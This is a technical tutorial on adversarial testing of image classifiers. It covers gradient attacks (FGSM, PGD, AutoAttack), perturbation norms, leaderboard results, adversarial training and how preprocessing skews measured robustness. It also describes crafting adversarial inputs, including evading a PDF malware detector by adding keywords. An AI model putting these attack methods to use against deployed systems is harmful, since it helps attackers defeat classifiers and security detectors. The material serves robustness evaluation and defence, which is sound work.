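# Testing models with adversarial examples during development: how preprocessing changes the measured robustness, and what the published results can show

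## What an adversarial test measures

An adversarial test is a search for inputs that make a machine-learning model fail. The tester starts with an input that the model handles correctly and looks for an alteration, within a stated limit, that produces a wrong or unwanted output. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Developers run these searches on image classifiers (programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories), malware detectors and language models. The result is usually a percentage, and it depends on the search as well as the model, because a careless search finds few failures. It also depends on preprocessing, which is everything that happens to an input before it reaches the trained network, such as resizing, cropping, rescaling of pixel values, compression and filtering.

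### A picture that becomes an ostrich

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly. For each one, they computed a pattern too faint for a person to notice and added it to the photograph. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in their published sample "ostrich". The sample was random, and the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files divide that scale into 255 steps, so a typical change was smaller than two steps.

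Biggio, Corona and colleagues came to the same problem from computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013). They altered a handwritten 3 until a classifier labelled it 7, and then turned to detectors of malicious PDF files. An attacker can easily add content to a PDF but can hardly remove any without corrupting the file, so the researchers measured the size of a change by the number of keywords added. Adding five to ten keywords got malicious files past a linear detector almost every time.

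Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes matter because their effects add up across the input. A linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If each value is raised by ε where its weight is positive and lowered by ε where its weight is negative, every change increases the sum. The total increase is ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. It therefore grows with n, even though no single value changes by more than ε.

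Random changes mostly cancel out. For a small colour image with 3,072 values and weights of equal size, a random pattern of plus and minus ε typically moves the sum about 55 times less than the aligned pattern does (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072). Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for aligned changes to work on them too, and a one-step attack based on this idea fooled a wide variety of them. Theoretical work on the phenomenon continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

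### Ordinary accuracy, random corruption and the worst case

An adversarial test measures how often a classifier is right when somebody searches for the most damaging small change to each input. Other tests measure its accuracy on ordinary inputs, or on inputs degraded by chance through noise, blur or bad weather.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes corruption robustness from adversarial robustness. Corruption robustness is a classifier's average performance under disturbances chosen without reference to that classifier, while adversarial robustness is its worst-case performance under small changes tailored to it. The paper's benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption to photographs, including shot noise, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity.

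The same network can score very differently under attack and under corruption. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard for both kinds of score. Several models appear in both its attack and corruption results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten categories. In the table below, "adversarial training" means training on attacked images.

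| Model | Ordinary images | Common corruptions | Under attack (no value changes by more than 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 73.46% | 0.00% |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training | 85.29% | 76.37% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training with extra data | 92.23% | 82.82% | 66.56% |

The network with ordinary training has the best score on clean images and the worst in both other columns. Someone who saw only its first two scores would have no reason to expect the third to be zero.

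The corruption and attack columns differ in how visible the change is as well as in who picks it, since snow or blur alters an image far more visibly than 8/255 per value. Szegedy and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on handwritten digits, using random noise and attacks of about the same size. Their three small networks mislabelled 2.0 to 2.1% of the unaltered test digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised the error to 2.2 to 2.6%, while attacks computed for the network being tested raised it to 100%.

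Random trials are a poor way to find rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure. This is a reason to run adversarial tests even where nobody expects an attacker. If a determined search within some limit finds no failures, random variation within that limit is unlikely to cause one. Variation outside the limit may still cause failures, and most of the limits that testers use don't cover fog.

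### The pipeline and the property under test

The pipeline applies preprocessing t to an input x and passes the result to a trained network f, which computes f(t(x)). The pipeline's answer is the category that f scores highest. An attacker who can alter the input before preprocessing adds a change δ, a list of numbers with one entry for each value in x, and the pipeline computes f(t(x + δ)). In a different test, the attacker alters the network's input directly, after preprocessing, and the network computes f(t(x) + δ).

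Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) needed this distinction in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, which studies a network that helps CERN operators align the crystals that steer stray particles out of the Large Hadron Collider's beam. The preprocessing rescales each window of sensor readings by its own mean and standard deviation, then pads it with zeros to a fixed length. An attack on the network alone could alter the padding, which no disturbance of the sensors can do.

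The tester also has to say how large δ may be. Two measures are common:

- The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single value.
- The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered input.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the test allows a perturbation to have. Croce and colleagues use 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet, whose photographs are larger. They took these values from earlier work, which chose them so that the true category of the picture should stay the same.

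A robustness score means little without its norm and ε, because the norms allow quite different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Changing every value by 8/255, the full ℓ∞ budget, gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Changing only one value by 0.5 just fits the ℓ2 budget but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget.

With these pieces, the property under test for an input x with right label y is:

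> For every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the pipeline f(t(x + δ)) gives the label y.

Fink and colleagues instead require that the label stay the same as it was for the unaltered input, whether or not it was correct. In an extreme case, a program that labeled every image "cat" would meet this requirement on every input. If the label had to be correct, the program would pass only on images of cats, which make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set.

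The budget is part of the threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any wrong label or one particular label. For a malware detector, often the only error that matters is labeling a malicious file as harmless. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and its gradients, which give the direction in which changing each input value moves the output. A black-box attacker has only the outputs. Carlini and colleagues want a threat model even from researchers with no interest in security, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute by replacing the whole image with another. Someone who wants to refute a claim about ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5 also has to find a failure within that limit.

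Testers report the outcome in two ways. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the pipeline still classifies correctly when attacked within the budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal, for a stated number of attempts. The two figures need not add up to 100%. Suppose a classifier is right on 95 of 100 images and an attack breaks 38 of those 95. Robust accuracy is 57%, because the five images the classifier got wrong before the attack also count against it. If the tester attacks only the 95 images, the attack success rate is 38 out of 95, or 40%. And if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, an attack that produces a different wrong label counts as a failure, even though the classifier is wrong.

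### Why the measured score is an upper bound

Suppose a classifier labels ten test images correctly. A weak attack finds adversarial examples for three of them, and the tester records a robust accuracy of 70%. A stronger attack on the same classifier, with the same budget, finds them for seven, and the figure drops to 30%.

Robustness must hold for every δ within the budget, so one successful attack disproves it for that image. Anyone can check the result by measuring the norm of δ, running x + δ through the pipeline and looking at the label.

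A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, because it tried only some of the possible changes. In an ordinary 8-bit image, a budget of 8/255 leaves most values 17 levels to choose from (eight up, eight down, or no change). For an image with 3,072 values, that makes up to 17^3,072 candidates, a number with 3,780 digits. No search can try more than a tiny fraction of them, and gradients only help it choose promising ones. Fink and colleagues call gradient attacks "sound but incomplete", a phrase from logic meaning that the counterexamples they find are real but they may miss others.

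So the true robust accuracy on the ten images is at most 30%, but the attack results alone cannot determine whether it is 30, 20, 10 or 0%. Calculating it exactly is impractical for large models because, as Croce and colleagues point out, the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general) even for single-layer networks. Certification methods give a lower bound, which is often far below the true value.

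Combining the results of the attacks already run may lower the bound further. If one of the three images that the weak attack broke is not among the strong attack's seven, then eight images have known adversarial examples and the bound falls to 20%. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends taking the worst result for each input across all attacks before averaging. Reporting only the most successful attack can mislead badly. If ten attacks each break a different one of ten images, every attack on its own leaves 90% accuracy, while the combined result is 0%.

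This problem has occurred in practice. Biggio and colleagues at first found neural networks much harder to evade than the other detectors they tried. The networks' output was nearly flat over large regions, so the search had no useful gradient to follow and stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that drew the altered files towards known harmless ones, they evaded the same networks much more successfully.

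More recent models show smaller versions of the same effect. In a 2026 copy of the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10, one entry scores 75.28% under the standard set of attacks, which would put it above the leader's 73.71%. A further attack, with gradients better suited to that model, lowers its score to 73.10%, which puts it second.

A tester can estimate ordinary accuracy from a sample of images. The estimate may be too high or too low, and a larger sample reduces the error. A weak attack, however, always makes the model look more robust than it is, and testing more images doesn't correct this. Strictly, the resulting upper bound on robustness applies only to the images tested, so extending it to new images adds sampling error. If the pipeline has random steps, the same input can receive different labels on different runs, and the tester has to decide what counts as correct before defining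 a bound.

### One property, and how it relates to intended behaviour

An adversarial test checks whether a model's label stays correct under changes of one stated kind and size. A good score therefore doesn't show that the model "behaves as intended" in general. A classifier could pass on every image and still fail when someone rotates the picture, or it could have learned a category from an accidental feature of the training photographs.

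A model's failure on an adversarial test supports broader conclusions than its success does. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded changes represent real threats only in a very limited way, but they think a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Goodfellow and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from such failures, that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts behind the labels. That may well be right for the networks they studied, but a network that resists the attacks has not necessarily learned those concepts, because resistance within a small ε is a much weaker requirement.

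A classifier can also lack the property and still behave as intended. The property is defined on the assumption that no change within the budget alters what the picture really shows. In one experiment by Biggio and colleagues, the attack changed a handwritten 3 so far that it looked like a mixture of 3 and 7. A classifier that answers "7" there has failed the test as written, though a person might well have given the same answer.

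## Choosing and running the attacks

Because a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, the tester tries to push it as low as the available computing time allows. The tester has to decide how much the input may change, which wrong answers count, what access the attack has to the model and how long the search may run.

### Budget, goal and access

The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, or about 3% and 1.6% of the full range of colour values. A value of 120 out of 255 can therefore end up anywhere from 112 to 128 on CIFAR-10 and from 116 to 124 on ImageNet. Some papers use 0.031 instead of 8/255, and RobustBench's leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, marks their entries because 0.031 is only 7.9/255. With that smaller budget, an attacker who has to save the result as an ordinary image file can change each value by at most seven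 levels rather than eight.

These budgets make a score comparable with published ones, and they may have little to do with a product's threat model. An attacker who can alter only a few pixels, but can alter those completely, calls for other norms:

- The ℓ1 norm, ‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δᵢ|, is the total amount of change.
- The ℓ0 norm is the number of values that change. For images, testers often count changed pixels instead.

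Targeted attacks often find more failures than untargeted ones, even when any wrong label counts as a failure. An untargeted attack only pushes the model away from the right label. With targeted attacks, the tester aims at several wrong labels in turn and counts every misclassification, whichever label comes out. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared targeted and untargeted versions of one attack on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 categories). The targeted version did better in 35 of 36 cases. For one model, the measured robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted version and 35.93% under the targeted one. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the targeted version tried nine targets per image and the untargeted version used five random restarts. On MNIST, a collection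 of handwritten digits, the untargeted version usually did better.

Developers have the model's weights and should let the attack use them, even if outsiders will never see those weights. Accuracy under a white-box attack is normally a lower bound on accuracy under attacks that lack the weights, and weights can leak. Black-box attacks are still worth running because they do not depend on the model's gradients. If one succeeds more often than a white-box attack, the gradients are probably misleading.

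### One gradient step, worked by hand

A white-box attack needs a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The most common loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the right label y. The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss rises with each input value. The single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, known as the fast gradient sign method, keeps only the signs in that list and moves every value by the full budget:

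> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

As an example, a linear classifier with three inputs answers "yes" when the score w·x + b is positive. With w = (2, −3, 1), b = −0.1 and x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), the score is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the classifier answers "yes", which we assume is correct.

The attack raises the loss by lowering the score, so it lowers the first and third values, whose weights are positive, and raises the second, whose weight is negative. If each value moves by ε, the score falls by (2 + 3 + 1)ε = 6ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.3/6 = 0.05, which is the ℓ∞ margin of the input. A step of 0.06 gives x′ = (0.44, 0.46, 0.54) and a score of 0.88 − 1.38 + 0.54 − 0.1 = −0.06, so the label flips. With a budget of 0.04, no attack could succeed, because the score can't fall below 0.06.

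The same input has a different margin in each norm. Under ℓ2 it is 0.3/√14, or about 0.08, and the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary moves each value in proportion to its weight. Under ℓ1 it is 0.3/3 = 0.1, and the smallest such change alters only the second value, which has the largest weight. Even for a classifier this small, defending against tiny changes spread evenly across the values is a different problem from defending against one concentrated change.

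For a linear model, one signed gradient step is the best possible ℓ∞ attack. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the input, so a direction computed at x may no longer be a good one by the time the input has moved the full distance ε. Testing with only one step therefore often overestimates robustness.

### PGD: steps, restarts and the choice of loss

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

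> xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection back into the allowed region. Under ℓ∞, the projection clips each value to within ε of the original and to the valid range from 0 to 1. Under ℓ2, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks any change longer than ε.

In the example above, with ε = 0.06 and α = 0.02, the score falls from 0.30 to 0.18, 0.06 and −0.06 over three steps, and the projection cancels a fourth. The result is the same as for the single step because a linear model's weights are the same for every input. PGD is more useful than the single step when the effective weights change with the input, as they do in a network.

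The tester chooses the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts. Each restart runs the attack again from a random point within the budget, and an image counts as broken if any run succeeds. A common step size is a quarter of ε, or 2/255 for the usual CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 8/255. Each step takes one forward pass to get the output and one backward pass to get the gradient. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, count each pass as one query, so three runs of 20 steps use 120 queries per image.

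A large number of steps is little evidence that an attack is strong. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes on well-known robust models. The loss mostly stopped rising after a few steps. With very small step sizes, it rose for longer but did not end up higher.

The choice of loss can matter far more. If w and b in the example are multiplied by 1,000, every input keeps its label and the margin is still 0.05, but the score becomes 300. The probability of "yes" is then p = 1/(1 + e⁻³⁰⁰), which a computer rounds to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy contains the factor 1 − p, which is now zero, so PGD never moves the input. The measured robustness is perfect, although the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

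Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were zero at almost every input value. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant, which cannot change any predicted label, made PGD work again.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that a tester would have nothing to tune. It runs four attacks with fixed settings.

AutoAttack begins with Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss. APGD is PGD with a step size that adjusts automatically. The step size starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and each update combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous movement. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if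 the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change at that check.

APGD then runs again with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) as its loss. Logits are the raw scores z that a network gives to the categories. With the scores in descending order, z_π₁ being the highest, the loss is

> DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃),

where the maximum runs over the wrong categories. If the right category scores 5 and the next two score 4 and 1, the DLR loss is −1/4. If the scores are 5,000, 4,000 and 1,000, it is still −1/4, so large scores no longer wipe out the gradient. The loss turns positive only when the label is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted version,

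> Targeted DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2),

and aims in turn at the nine wrong categories t with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10 that is all of them.

In Croce and Hein's tests, the best fixed-step PGD left an average robust accuracy over 43 models of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with untargeted DLR. APGD, which adjusts its own step size, left 54.00% and 48.53%. Changing the loss therefore lowered robust accuracy by four to five points, and the self-adjusting step size lowered it by one or two.

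The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) searches for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of raising a loss within a fixed budget. It treats the boundary between the correct category and a target category as flat near the current point and moves towards it. In the linear example the boundary is flat, so FAB finds the margin of 0.05 directly. FAB still uses gradients, but of the logits instead of a loss, and Croce and Hein report that it appears to work on some models where gradient masking defeats other attacks.

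Square Attack needs only the model's output scores, not its gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image, using up to 5,000 queries, and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error.

The table below gives Croce and Hein's results for five models with different weak points. Each entry is the model's robust accuracy after the attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The ε is 0.3 for the MNIST model, 0.031 for the k-winners model and 8/255 for the rest.

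| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, modified training loss | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all network | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| CIFAR-10, bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
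| MNIST, standard adversarial training | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

On the model with standard adversarial training, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a percentage point, so a tester could have used any of them. The model with a modified training loss appears highly robust when the attack uses cross-entropy, but it has no robustness. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps as the input changes. FAB found no failures on this network and left it at its ordinary accuracy of 79.28%. Square Attack, which these jumps don't hinder, was the most effective attack there. No single attack reduced the bilateral model's accuracy below 31%, but the attacks succeeded on partly different images and together reduced it to 29.35%.

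Targeted APGD with the DLR loss is the safest choice for someone who can run only one of the four attacks. On the deterministic models, it was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while cross-entropy APGD was as much as 89 points behind, Square Attack 70 and FAB 59. But on networks with random components, cross-entropy APGD did best.

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence and tries each one only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break, so a fragile model takes fewer queries to test. Scionis and colleagues measured a range from 192 queries for a model with no ℓ∞ robustness to 6,691 for one that stayed correct on two thirds of the images.

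The fixed settings suit only some models. Croce and colleagues' leaderboard excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, random steps, or an optimisation loop that runs on each input, because no standard attack works reliably on all of them. Many preprocessing defences have at least one of these features and need attacks built for them.

### The re-evaluation of 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 recent papers, most from leading conferences. For all but one of the 49 models without random components, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For one MNIST model, robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

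In the exception, AutoAttack fell 0.03 points short of the designers' own attack, which used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, far more computation than AutoAttack uses. AutoAttack also lowered all nine results for models with random components, seven of them by more than 10 points.

These drops also changed the ranking, so choosing a model by its published robust accuracy could mean choosing the weaker one. One newer CIFAR-10 defence had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 47.04% for standard adversarial training from 2018. Under AutoAttack, the newer defence scored 26.93% and the older one 44.04%.

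Some of the original papers reported results on only part of the test set, so small differences between the two sets of figures mean little, but drops of 30 points do matter. The researchers behind these defences had generally tried to attack them, and some had followed published guidelines, which is why Croce and Hein argued for a fixed test that leaves less to judgment. They presented AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim that it finds the worst case.

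### The leaderboard in 2026

Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (July 2026) analysed the 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboards. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list had 98 of them, none published after 2024, and their average robust accuracy was 53.44%. Bunzel names MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 as the most robust, with 93.6% accuracy on ordinary images and 75.28% under AutoAttack.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) instead ranks a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues first. The difference very likely comes from the additional attack described in the previous section, which moves MeanSparse down to second.

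The top entry was 65.87% at the end of 2020, and the record has since risen about eight points to 73.71%. ImageNet remains harder despite its smaller ε. Its 30 leaderboard models average 46.69%, and the best of the ten models that Scionis and colleagues tested scored 53.9% under AutoAttack.

### Searching for the smallest change

AutoAttack tests one budget at a time. Scionis and colleagues used only attacks that, like FAB, search for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. If the smallest changes such an attack finds for four images are 2/255, 6/255, 9/255 and 12/255, the measured robust accuracy on those images is 75% at a budget of 4/255, 50% at 8/255 and 25% at 10/255. One run therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at every budget.

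They recorded how seven such attacks progressed on 17 models. To build combinations, they repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack gained the most per extra query, stopping at totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They then compared the combinations with AutoAttack on 13 other models at the usual budgets.

With 12,000 queries, the new combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models under ℓ2, where it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points. For one ImageNet model, robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. The combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models under ℓ1 but only 5 under ℓ∞, where AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points.

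AutoAttack performs well in the ℓ∞ test that most papers report, but published ℓ2 scores for ImageNet models may be several percentage points too high. Scionis and colleagues also claim a larger advantage over AutoAttack when they compare whole curves. That comparison is less convincing, because they measured every method against the best results of their own pool of attacks and reconstructed AutoAttack's curve from ten points. The pool also contains no black-box attack, so it could miss the failures that Square Attack found in the k-winners-take-all network.

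The curves show that model rankings depend on the budget, ε. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five places as ε varied. Some movement is inevitable, because models rank by ordinary accuracy when ε is tiny. Curves that cross beyond the standard budget are more worrying, but Scionis and colleagues observed only one such crossing under ℓ∞.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on three versions of a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of clothing. One version had ordinary training and two had adversarial training, with ε of 0.1 and 0.2. The version with ordinary training typically failed at the first step, while the adversarially trained versions often lasted many steps or survived all 20.

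Durgule concludes that the average loss during an attack is a poor guide to robustness, because the two robust versions had similar loss curves (0.388 and 0.440 at the last step) but scored 8.35% and 68.24% at a budget of 0.2. However, the loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two versions scored 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar curves. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from one author's tests of one small network on one simple dataset.

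Recording the step at which the model first misclassifies each image is easy and useful. If some of these first errors occur in the last few steps, the run was too short.

### Adversarial training, and norms it does not cover

The most robust models on the leaderboard come from adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, write it as

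> min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where θ stands for the network's weights and the sum runs over the training images. For each batch, the developer attacks the current network to find a damaging δ (the inner maximum) and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images (the outer minimum).

The attack used during training has to be short. Ten PGD steps make each training step take roughly eleven times as much compute, so Singh and colleagues use only two steps of APGD. Methods that need less compute can fail at larger perturbation budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that FreeAT, one such method, scored 40.23% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and zero at 16/255, while training with ten-step PGD scored 46.95% and 22.29%.

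Robust models also lose accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a related architecture and found average gaps of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and 8.52 points on ImageNet.

Adversarial training protects best against changes like those it used. Singh and colleagues trained ImageNet models against ℓ∞ attacks only and then tested them with AutoAttack under three norms:

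| Model and training | Ordinary images | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | ℓ2, ε = 2 | ℓ1, ε = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, basic training | 64.0% | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem, basic training | 64.2% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 18.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, starting from a pre-trained network | 69.4% | 41.6% | 42.4% | 18.9% |
| The same, with heavy data augmentation | 71.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
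| ViT-S with convolutional stem, full training recipe | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

The columns use unrelated budgets, so a model that scores 40% under ℓ2 and 38% under ℓ∞ isn't necessarily more robust to ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ1 budget of 75 lets an attack turn 75 of an image's 150,528 colour values from fully off to fully on. Changing every value by 4/255 barely alters any of them, but the total change has an ℓ1 norm of about 2,360.

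The models have to be compared within each column. The two with basic training are almost equal under ℓ∞, so a team that tested only that norm would have no reason to prefer either. But the model with the convolutional stem, a small change to the layers that first process the image, is eleven points more accurate under ℓ2 and more than twice as accurate under ℓ1. Heavy augmentation (strong random alterations of the training images) then raised the ℓ∞ score of the pre-trained ConvNeXt-T by 4.9 points, while its ℓ2 and ℓ1 scores fell by about four points each. Developers who looked only at ℓ∞, the norm they trained for, would have recorded that as an improvement.

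Scionis and colleagues found wider gaps on CIFAR-10. A model trained for ℓ∞ kept 66.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 7.8% under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 12. One trained for ℓ1 kept 51.7% under ℓ1 and 35.7% under ℓ∞. Training on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together gave 40.3% under ℓ1 and 36.0% under ℓ∞, both lower than the model trained for that norm alone.

Few-pixel attacks are even harsher, and the choice of attack matters even more. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests attacks that may change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. One model trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks had a robust accuracy of 60.9% under the weakest attack and 7.4% under the strongest. A model trained against sparse changes had 31.9% under the strongest attack.

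Robustness can also fail to carry over to a larger budget in the same norm. The accuracy of Durgule's network trained at ε = 0.1 fell from 72.98% to 8.35% when the budget doubled, while the version trained at 0.2 lost about seven percentage points.

### A schedule for development

Running everything on every version of a model would cost too much, and most versions do not deserve it. A workable schedule spends little on early versions and keeps some attacks back:

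| Stage | Attacks | Approximate cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| Each saved checkpoint during training | 20-step PGD, one run, on a fixed sample of images | 40 queries |
| Choosing between a few candidates | Targeted APGD with the DLR loss, 40 steps, three runs | 240 queries |
| Release candidate | Full AutoAttack at the standard budget, plus a curve over several budgets | Up to about 7,000 queries for AutoAttack, and 4,000 to 12,000 for the curve |
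| Final check | Attacks and norms that played no part in training or in choosing the model | Depends on the attack |

PGD runs at the checkpoints are meant to catch sudden collapses and show the trend, but their absolute scores are not very reliable. When training also uses PGD with cross-entropy, an occasional run with the DLR loss takes little compute and helps guard against misleading scores, like the 89.48% that turned out to be zero.

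For the middle stage, Singh and colleagues used this same short attack when they had many models to compare. Its results were within 1 to 2% of full AutoAttack's, which is close enough to separate models that differ by five points but not models that differ by one. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reduced computation by leaving out FAB and using a quarter of the CIFAR test images. The resulting scores were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's.

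Extra queries can only lower a robustness curve, so a short test is sometimes enough to reject a candidate model. Scionis and colleagues give an example in which a new model's curve after 4,000 queries already lay below an established model's curve after 12,000. A candidate whose curve is higher after 4,000 queries still has to go through the full test, because the remaining 8,000 could bring it below the established model's.

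A team should also test a release candidate on images it didn't use in the earlier stages. If it saves 50 checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest PGD score, it has partly selected for luck on the images used to compare them. All the candidates also need the same input size for their scores to be comparable, because changing the resolution changes what a given ε means.

Attacks kept back for the final check can help show whether a model has been fitted to the attacks used during development. Developers who adjust a model each time AutoAttack breaks it are fitting the model to AutoAttack, even if they never train on its output. Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks on leaderboard models partly to guard against this. For a model trained with ℓ∞ PGD, it is sensible to hold back an ℓ1 attack, a few-pixel attack and a black-box attack that nobody used during development. If one of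 these exposes a weakness and the team retrains the model to fix it, that attack has become part of development, and the next release needs a different one for its final check.

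## Testing the whole pipeline instead of the network alone

By default, most attack software adds the perturbation δ to the network's own input, after the preprocessing t, and so tests f(t(x) + δ). Someone who submits a photograph or disturbs a sensor can only change the input before preprocessing, which gives f(t(x + δ)).

The two tests can disagree in either direction. Suppose the preprocessing takes three sensor readings, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Readings of 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If a fault adds 1 to every reading, or doubles them all, the network still receives the same three numbers, so a large change to the real input has no effect. An attack on the network's input can raise only the middle value, from 0 to 0.1. No set of readings can produce the resulting values, because they add up to 0.1 and normalised readings always add up to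 zero. A failure found this way makes the pipeline look less robust than it is.

A test can also make the pipeline look more robust than it is. An attack on the network's input cannot exploit a weakness in the preprocessing, and testers can easily set its perturbation limit too low because the preprocessed values have different units. An attack on the original input that ignores the preprocessing may mostly change details that the preprocessing removes.

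### Fixed normalisation is a change of units

Image classifiers usually normalise pixel values with constants computed once from the training images. The preprocessing is t(x) = (x − μ)/σ, with a fixed mean μ and standard deviation σ, so

> t(x + δ) = t(x) + δ/σ.

Every change to the picture corresponds to exactly one change after normalisation, 1/σ times as large. Testing the whole pipeline is therefore equivalent to testing the network alone, provided that the tester divides the picture's perturbation budget by σ when testing the network alone.

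When normalisation divides pixel values by σ = 0.25, a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) in pixel values becomes about 0.125. A tester who forgets this and applies 8/255 to the normalised values allows a change of only 8/255 × 0.25 = 2/255 in the picture, a quarter of the intended budget. The attack runs without an error, and the measured robust accuracy is too high.

The valid range needs the same conversion. If μ is 0.5, pixel values from 0 to 1 become normalised values from −2 to 2. An attack that still clips to the range from 0 to 1 forces every pixel value to between 0.5 and 0.75. This changes most pictures by far more than the budget, so the robust accuracy is likely to be too low.

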